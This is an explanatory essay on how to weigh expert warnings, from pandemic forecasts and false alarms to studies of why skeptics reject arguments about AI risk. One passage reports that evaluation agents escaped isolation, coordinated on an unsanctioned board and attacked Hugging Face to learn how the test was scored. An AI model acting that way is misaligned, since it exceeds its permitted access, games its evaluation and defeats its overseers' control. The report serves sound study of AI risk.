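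Replies appeared within days. Links Medicus' *Editorial by John P.A. Ioannidis* (2020) lists one from the same website, STAT, titled "We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19". Taleb and Bar-Yam, in a conversation summarised in *ERRORS 101*, argued that people should act without reliable data when the whole system is at risk. Both sides accepted that the data were poor but disagreed about whether governments should wait for better data. If infections double every four days, a two-week delay multiplies them by about 11, whereas a government can lift a two-week closure on the fifteenth day. This favours acting first, but much less so for a six-month closure, and Ioannidis was right that governments needed random testing before committing to one.

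### How far out the experts were

In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) tested a larger group. In April 2020 they asked 2,086 laypeople and 140 British experts, mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, for four forecasts about the end of the year. Each participant gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the answer. If people judged their uncertainty well, about 25 percent of outcomes would fall outside their ranges.

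| Question | Outcome | Median estimate: experts | Median estimate: laypeople | Outcome outside range: experts | Outcome outside range: laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 64% | 90% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 60% | 92% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 58% | 90% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 43% | 80% |

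The experts were far too confident, and the laypeople were even more so. Being good with numbers helped only a little. Laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test still gave ranges that missed the outcome between 73 and 90 percent of the time. Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, and only 19 of the 140 were epidemiologists, so government advisers may have done better. The researchers also asked for the best estimate first, which tends to make people's ranges too narrow.

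Specialists had trouble forecasting the pandemic even a week or two ahead. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys of infectious disease modellers. In the one from 16 and 17 March, 18 modellers forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. Their combined 80 percent range was 10,500 to 81,500, but the count was 139,061. Their range for American deaths in the whole of 2020 reached 1.2 million and was wide enough to contain the outcome. By early May, forecasters on the public website Metaculus, most of them not specialists, gave a much narrower range for those deaths, from 120,000 to 460,000, which also contained the outcome.

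Experts' forecasts can also be too high, so a reader should not always adjust them upwards. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, only 37 percent of published forecasts came within 50 percent of the true number of deaths, and four of the seven presented as best cases were still too high. The experts' consistent fault in both epidemics was overconfidence, so a reader does better to widen their ranges than to shift them.

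### Swine flu in 1976

Officials who act on a warning can also be wrong, and the standard example is an American vaccination campaign. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, describes it in detail. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus, and one died. The virus resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists believed that every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. Two popular theories, one that epidemics came every eleven years and one that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy, both predicted an epidemic the following winter.

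President Gerald Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate all of the roughly 200 million Americans. About 40 million were vaccinated before officials suspended the campaign in December because of a rare nerve disorder, Guillain-Barré syndrome. It was affecting one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccinations and the lawsuits that followed cost about $225 million in total.

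The decision to prepare seems more reasonable than its reputation suggests. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, spending $135 million made sense as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 4 to 7 percent. At the final cost of $225 million, the threshold was about 6 to 12 percent. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong even in hindsight.

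Officials handled dissent badly. One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, which would have kept most of the protection and avoided the injuries. The committee never properly discussed this in its meeting. According to some accounts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. Their concern had some basis, since the 1957 epidemic arrived before most of the vaccine had reached people. But later evidence supported waiting. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, only four developed symptoms, all minor.

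### The pandemic of 2009

In 2009 another swine flu did spread around the world, and the WHO declared a pandemic in June. British planners prepared for up to 65,000 deaths, and 457 people in Britain died. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated about 6 million people. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities of wasting public money and frightening people without cause.

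The critics were right that the scale of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic had been exaggerated, but any who thought nothing had happened were wrong. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but most people who died were never tested. Dawood and colleagues (2012) later estimated that about 284,000 people died in the first year and that roughly 80 percent of them were under 65. A warning that is correct about an event but badly exaggerates its size in one country can therefore look to the public like a false alarm.

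### Crying wolf

Officials often worry that false alarms teach people to ignore the next warning. The best evidence comes from weather warnings, which are frequent enough to study statistically. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people than otherwise expected, and injured 14 to 32 percent more, in places where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

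Surveys point the other way. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The false alarm rate in people's own counties did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. People also didn't know the rate, and thought warnings were more accurate than they are. A rate that residents can't perceive seems unlikely to make them complacent, so something else about places with more false alarms may explain part of the extra deaths. However, the survey is weaker evidence than the death records in one respect, because it measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

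*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Participants made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high, but also when it was very low, presumably because advice that rarely gives false alarms misses more real frosts. Lowering the rate slightly made no clear difference.

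False alarms probably do some harm when they are very common, but an occasional one seems to do little. How far this applies to catastrophes is uncertain. Someone in Alabama may hear several tornado warnings a year and can look out of the window after each one to see whether it was right. But people hear an official pandemic warning perhaps once in ten years, and newspapers and politicians tell them afterwards whether it was justified.

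### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A skeptic who wants a base rate for false alarms needs a list of past warnings. Hansen and Tickner searched for cases in which critics said governments had regulated something harmless, and found 88, many of them in a few books attacking health scares. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce the risk and later science showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist.

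| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine false alarms are a 1977 warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes cancer in rats by a mechanism that seems not to apply to people; American reluctance to approve irradiated food; and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precautions.

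The figure of four in 88 can't support that conclusion, because it depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. The vaccine scare was false and led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Cases without a clear answer don't count either, and science rarely proves that something is harmless. If all 32 undecided cases and all 11 unregulated ones were false, the total would be 47, or 53 percent. Some of them were surely real, so that is too high, but the true share could lie almost anywhere between 5 and 53 percent.

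A bigger problem is that Hansen and Tickner took their cases from critics of regulation, who had put them forward as embarrassing mistakes, so the cases aren't a representative sample of all warnings, or even of warnings that led to regulation. Comparing their number with the number of neglected warnings in the European Environment Agency's earlier volume can't show whether false alarms or neglected warnings are more common, because the editors of that volume chose its cases for having been neglected.

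Hansen and Tickner found good evidence of harm in 28 of the 88 cases that the critics had cited as false alarms. The 28 include global warming, damage to the ozone layer, and second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Hansen and Tickner admit that another researcher might sort some cases differently. But if they are roughly right, a confident claim that a past warning was a false alarm needs as much checking as the warning did.

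### Looking for Cassandras

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R.P. Eddy tried to identify the warnings worth hearing. Their book *Warnings* (2017) is about people they call Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke summarises it in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*. They studied cases such as Ivor van Heerden, who warned that the New Orleans levees could not withstand a storm like Hurricane Katrina, and a Boston accountant who warned about Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment fund. From these they drew up a checklist, the "Cassandra Coefficient", with four parts:

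- **The warning:** the disaster has never happened before, or sounds outlandish, and there is something people could do about it.
- **The decision-makers:** nobody is clearly responsible, the subject is too complex for them, or they dislike the likely remedy.
- **The person warning:** a proven technical expert who relies on data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible, often with an off-putting manner.
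- **The critics:** they have money or reputation at stake, or say that now is not the time.

Some of these signs are sensible. According to MIT News, Clarke told an MIT audience that real Cassandras show their data to other experts and say "prove me wrong". This resembles the best sign for judging experts, which is how they handle objections. Other signs mostly explain why people ignore warnings, and people ignore false warnings for the same reasons.

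The main objection is that Clarke and Eddy chose their cases by outcome. Big Think describes them as "sifting through history to find past Cassandras". Suppose their checklist fits nine out of ten ignored warnings that came true. It might also fit half of the ignored warnings that came to nothing, and if false warnings greatly outnumber true ones, most of the warnings it picked out would be false. To learn whether the checklist separates true warnings from false ones, Clarke and Eddy would have had to apply it to a similar set of failed warnings. A reader made the same point in a comment on Clarke's article, saying that someone who started a blog for every big city, each predicting economic collapse, would be right about a few of them and would deserve no credit.

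In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor, a professional investor, tests the checklist from Clarke and Eddy's book. The book praises an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, but the reviewer says that thousands of equally competent people issue such warnings about companies, and that those who prove right look much like those who prove wrong. When he applied the checklist to Madoff, a case from the book, the person giving the warning scored high, the decision-makers scored moderate, and the warning itself and its critics scored low, so he would have given the warning fairly low priority. When he tried the checklist on other warnings, he kept arriving at "a firm 'maybe'". He grants that Clarke and Eddy chose their current warnings with above-average skill, but doubts that they explained how they did it.

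Those current warnings are a fairer test, because Clarke and Eddy chose them before anyone knew the outcome. They include artificial intelligence, gene editing, asteroid impacts, rising seas and pandemics. The reviewer complained in 2018 that experts would call preparations for a pandemic inadequate however good they were, and two years later the pandemic came. This counts only slightly in the book's favour, because the world had had four flu pandemics in the preceding hundred years, and an undated warning of another pandemic was almost bound to come true.

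## Why skeptics reject arguments for AI risk

Unlike old forecasts of warming or Covid-19 cases, a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 cannot yet be checked. Researchers can still study why skeptics reject the argument. They have had skeptics examine it in detail, asked what evidence would change their minds, and scored shorter-term forecasts by skeptics and worried experts.

### Eight weeks of argument

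The most thorough attempt was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would settle their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran it in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

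The study recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. It also recruited eleven people who were worried about AI, mostly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The skeptics read essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, who has defended cluster thinking, and most of them asked specialists questions. The two groups debated on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, each an hour long. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

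| | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median risk at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics hardly changed their forecasts, and their arguments explained little of the drop in the concerned group's median. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

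Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap that remained. The two sides might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer term, or disagreed about something deeper than AI.

Misunderstanding probably explains little of the disagreement. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments mostly matched the opponents' own list. Both groups reported, for example, that skeptics think killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the skeptics' account left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. So the skeptics may have understood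 each reason for worry without seeing why their opponents treated catastrophe as the default.

The result is also weak evidence about people who have never heard the argument. Rosenberg and colleagues chose skeptics who still gave low estimates after months in a forecasting tournament on such risks, so people whom the argument easily persuades would not have qualified.

### What would change a skeptic's mind

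Participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the main dispute, that would have answers by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the best. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The skeptics' median answers to some of these questions were:

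| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of existential catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% |
| AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| An AI, acting on its own, intentionally sways a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% |
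| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system because it sought power | 5% | 0.2% |

The best crux in the study for narrowing the gap between the two sides was whether METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find such abilities by 2030. This was mainly because the concerned group would worry less if nobody had found any by then. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk would be ten times higher if AI were found to have them, but the skeptics thought that very unlikely. Even this crux would settle little between one pair that Rosenberg and colleagues analysed. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9 percent (both names are aliases). If METR finds the abilities, Blake's estimate barely changes and Yael's rises to 30.5 percent, so they disagree more than before. If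 it doesn't, Yael's falls to 19.4 percent. Both think the second outcome is more likely, so on average they can expect the gap of nearly 23 percentage points to shrink by about one.

Skeptics can expect small changes like these without being stubborn. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising that estimate above 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent risk already amounts to a 0.1 percent risk.

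Some of the evidence the skeptics asked for has since arrived. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

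These findings don't justify answering "yes" to METR's question, which requires that an AI can devise effective strategies for replication, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". Breaking out of isolation and attacking another company's systems is a related but different achievement. The attack comes closer to the last event in the table, because that question lists autonomous hacking as a power-seeking behaviour. But the question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system, and stopping one evaluation may not count. The deadliest event in the table has not happened, since AIs have never killed large numbers of people.

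The two sides can also interpret the same incident differently. Someone who already expects AI systems to seek power will notice that hundreds of agents broke rules to get something useful for their task. A skeptic can answer that the agents were cheating on a test and showed no interest in harming anyone. One skeptic in the study had objected in advance that even a "yes" from METR might mean AI only barely had the abilities, and that it would lead people to strengthen their safeguards. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found the detailed criteria confusing because one seemed far harder than the rest and would take a team of human engineers.

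AI has also passed milestones that neither group thought likely. The median skeptic gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 10 percent. AI has since solved well-known open problems in mathematics. But the skeptics had said that such an event would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group had said it would slightly lower theirs. The skeptics wanted evidence that AI would act dangerously rather than evidence of its ability.

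People don't always predict correctly what will change their minds. The concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several of them then lowered theirs because policymakers were paying attention.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work, with a median probability of 90 percent among skeptics and 88 percent in the concerned group. They also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, meaning extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

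| When the harm happens | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100.)

The two groups agree partly because the question is broad, counting a long period of misery that people cause with AI the same as extinction. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median skeptic said 1 percent and the median concerned participant said 32 percent. Timing also matters a great deal. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450.

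Skeptics explained the long delay by pointing to self-driving cars, where the last few difficult tasks have taken far longer than the first ones. They expected robots to improve more slowly than software and thought AI might run short of useful training data. They put the chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely at 20 percent, compared with 4 percent in the concerned group.

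Many skeptics did not find their own estimates reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Even the group's median estimate of 0.12 percent implies nearly 10 million expected deaths in a world of about 8 billion people, if the catastrophe is extinction. An expected loss that large gives a skeptic ample reason to read arguments about AI risk, though not to accept their conclusions.

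### Distrust of long arguments

The fourth explanation was that the groups reason differently about any unfamiliar future. The evidence for this is mostly what participants wrote. Skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly and rarely in the way a theory predicts. Three of them said their main disagreement with the other side was about the long series of steps leading to extinction. One said that theories usually fail when tested against reality unless they have a firm basis in something like mathematics.

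Concerned participants also multiplied probabilities, but started from the opposite assumption. One of them, under the alias Teshi, explained that skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply to get a low risk, while the concerned list the things that must go right for it to survive and multiply to get a low chance of survival. As in the example of six steps at 80 percent each, the result depends heavily on which outcome is split into steps, and the arithmetic doesn't justify either choice. The skeptics appealed to hundreds of thousands of years of human survival, and the concerned group to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

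Many machine-learning researchers may be similarly skeptical. A reader commenting on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that they doubt abstract argument can establish much without directly relevant data. On this account, researchers can accept that the future may be extraordinary, but they think theory alone can't justify a confident claim that it will be.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory, because anyone who predicts a break with history must explain why history is a poor guide. Another replied that this didn't help the group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. That reader considered the argument's failure to persuade skilled forecasters an extremely strong signal that it was not good enough.

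The forecasters' rejection of an argument is stronger evidence against it if they would have accepted a sound one. Suppose a skeptic who distrusts all long arguments rejects 90 percent of sound ones and 95 percent of unsound ones. This skeptic has a high threshold for accepting arguments but barely distinguishes sound ones from unsound ones, so a rejection should lower an onlooker's confidence that an argument is sound only from 50 to 49 percent. Rejections from ten more skeptics add little if all eleven follow the same rule.

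The skeptics in the project spent two working weeks on the subject and raised specific objections that an opponent can check and try to answer, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places. Their rejection of the arguments therefore deserves some weight. But most of the things they said would persuade them were demonstrations or changes of mind by people like themselves, so we can't conclude from the project that they would have recognised a sound theoretical argument.

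Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 6 percent. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question would not change theirs. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw a change of mind among trusted peers as a sign of new evidence, rather than something to copy. That is reasonable, but it makes each group slow to learn from evidence that convinces only the other group.

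### Scoring the forecasters

The skeptics came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives for sharing good arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

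By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Four questions concerned AI's performance on hard tests, and these are the average probabilities that each group had given to the results that AI achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
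|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On each of the four tests, the experts had given the true result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models probably explains all four, so the evidence is much weaker.

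The experts therefore deserve somewhat more trust than the superforecasters on how fast AI will improve. This weakens the skeptical argument that dangerous AI will not arrive before 2100, but it does much less to support the rest of the case for AI risk. Both sides of the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about whether it would develop dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone and whether people would stop it, and none of the four tests measures those things.

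The experts' advantage may also reflect a general habit of expecting rapid change in one's own field. Specialists in climate technology overestimated progress by more than superforecasters did. The specialists' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

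Across all the scored questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks, including AI, were all close to zero. Neither skeptics nor worried experts can therefore use these scores to argue for the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent over the experts' 3 percent, or the reverse.

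The scores also don't show that skill is irrelevant to judging long-run risk. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, which makes real correlations look weaker. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as 0.15, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including some about AI's wider effects.

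### Do experts know the argument they reject?

Superforecasters are not AI specialists, but they had studied the argument for weeks, which many specialists have not done. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 percent replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers.

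Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
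| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
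| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

At least a fifth of the experts must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are overstated, since the two shares add up to 120 percent. A person can take a danger seriously and still think others exaggerate it. Field found that answers fell into two clusters: people who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks were overstated and to want AGI sooner, while those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to have drives for self-preservation and to want more caution.

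Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. This claim is central to most arguments for AI risk. The abstract says that only 21 percent of experts "had heard of" it, but the detailed results show that 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, about 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Respondents were also unfamiliar with some technical terms and textbook theory in general, since 43 percent had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine learning theory.

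People who knew about AI safety ideas were more worried. Fifteen percent of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The survey can't show whether unfamiliarity with safety research causes people to dismiss the risk. Dismissal could just as easily cause unfamiliarity, since someone who thinks the danger is far-fetched has little reason to read about it. Safety researchers also account for part of the difference in views, because they know the terms and were worried enough to choose the job. About 25 respondents knew the term "scalable oversight", and about four of them thought AI could always be turned off. If ten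 of the 25 were safety researchers who all disagreed, the share who agreed among the other 15 would be 27 percent, and the gap with respondents who didn't know the term would shrink by about half. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

The adversarial collaboration partly tests Field's suggestion. Its skeptics learned the arguments thoroughly and still disagreed, so people can be skeptical without being unfamiliar with the arguments. Unfamiliarity may still explain why some machine-learning researchers who have never encountered the arguments dismiss them, which could be tested by presenting the arguments to those researchers.

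Field tried this on a small scale by randomly assigning each respondent one of four texts to read. The first was an essay by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why advanced AI may not do what people want. The second was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning about several technologies. The third was a vivid account of rapid AI progress from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about preventing AI misuse, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. After reading, respondents rated the nine statements again.

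Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from chance, and the effect of the warnings wasn't clearly different from that of the *WIRED* article. Respondents found Russell's essay the most convincing. After the readings, 87 people remained, or about 22 for each text, so a simple comparison of two texts would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Short texts rarely change opinions that much, so the experiment can't rule out a useful effect, and larger experiments on persuasion are better suited to testing for one.

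### Objections in people's own words

Field based the survey's statements on interviews that Vael Gates conducted with around 100 AI experts in 2022. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their reactions. Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 of the transcripts and turned the nine most common points into statements. Gates also reported that machine-learning researchers preferred to read technical, less philosophical material by other machine-learning researchers, though this may not be the material that would persuade them.

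Several of Field's respondents found the text they had read implausible because it extended trends. One pointed out that if the number of transistors on a chip kept growing as it has, transistors would eventually be smaller than the smallest physically meaningful length. The respondent was right that no trend continues forever, and anyone whose argument needs one to continue for decades must defend that assumption. But the respondent also said that trends "cannot be used to predict the future". In the forecasting tournament, a rule that simply extended trends for a few years did at least as well as the individual experts and superforecasters.

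Other respondents were more concerned about other harms from AI. One wrote that the pressing problem was unethical companies using AI, and another worried about slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Members of the public raise similar objections. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a public statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more. Fewer people said that AI would not cause extinction.

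Some skeptics may accept every step of the argument and still think AI risk deserves less attention than hunger or climate change. More evidence that the danger is real would not answer their objection unless it also showed that the danger is larger than those problems or easier to reduce.

Prominent institutions have made this objection too, sometimes with accusations about motive. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed warnings of catastrophe as "fearmongering narratives" and suggested that they distract from real problems and benefit technology companies. *Big bang, low bar* replies that *Nature* can't have had the expertise to dismiss Russell and other leading scientists so confidently, and that the bar for taking a warning seriously should be low when the possible harm is this large. That is a reason to read improbable warnings and investigate the risk,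 but it doesn't show that the risk matters more than the problems *Nature* wanted to discuss.

### How many researchers are worried?

People arguing that AI is a serious risk often cite surveys of AI researchers, which skeptics dispute. The largest, run by the research group AI Impacts, had 2,778 respondents in 2023. Field notes that roughly 40 percent of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent. Critics object that only about 15 percent of invited researchers took part, and that worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. They also argue that asking for the probability of extinction leads people to give a number for something they had never seriously considered.

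The wording affected the answers. Respondents asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power gave a median of 5 percent. Those asked for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI gave a median of 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. The size of the difference suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and that neither median should be treated as precise.

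The surveyors reply that they paid people to take part and limited what the invitation revealed about the questions, so worry about extinction should not have been a strong reason to accept. They also point out that concern was widespread under every wording they tried. These replies are reasonable, but they don't rule out bias from people who guessed the topic or stopped partway through.

Non-response alone probably doesn't explain most of the concern in these surveys. If only 20 percent of non-respondents shared the view that 40 percent of respondents held, the overall share would still be 23 percent. It would fall to 10 percent only if fewer than one in twenty non-respondents shared that view. The surveys are therefore good evidence that a substantial minority of AI researchers think catastrophe is a real possibility, but poor evidence of how likely catastrophe is.

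## Experiments that try to persuade people of AI risk

Field gave each text to only about 22 experts, too few to detect a modest effect. Other researchers and campaigners have tested arguments for AI risk on larger and less expert audiences, including blog readers, paid survey-takers and a lecture audience at Harvard. These audiences usually became a little more worried. It is less clear how much of the change came from the arguments, and none of the studies could check whether people's estimates became more accurate.

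### Four essays and a control

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports a 2016 experiment in which Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI could be dangerous, and the fifth, a control, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names from the essays. Seventy percent of readers said they finished their essay.

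Concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The AI essays raised concern significantly more than the control did, but their effects did not differ significantly from one another. A month later, about two-thirds of the increase remained.

Alexander also asked about individual steps of the argument. The average rating of how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and the rating for human-level AI by 2100 rose from 5.7 to 5.9. The essays concentrated on different steps, but he found little sign that any essay did best on particular steps. Readers may have become more worried in general and raised all their answers a little, rather than weighing each reason, but the data were too noisy to tell.

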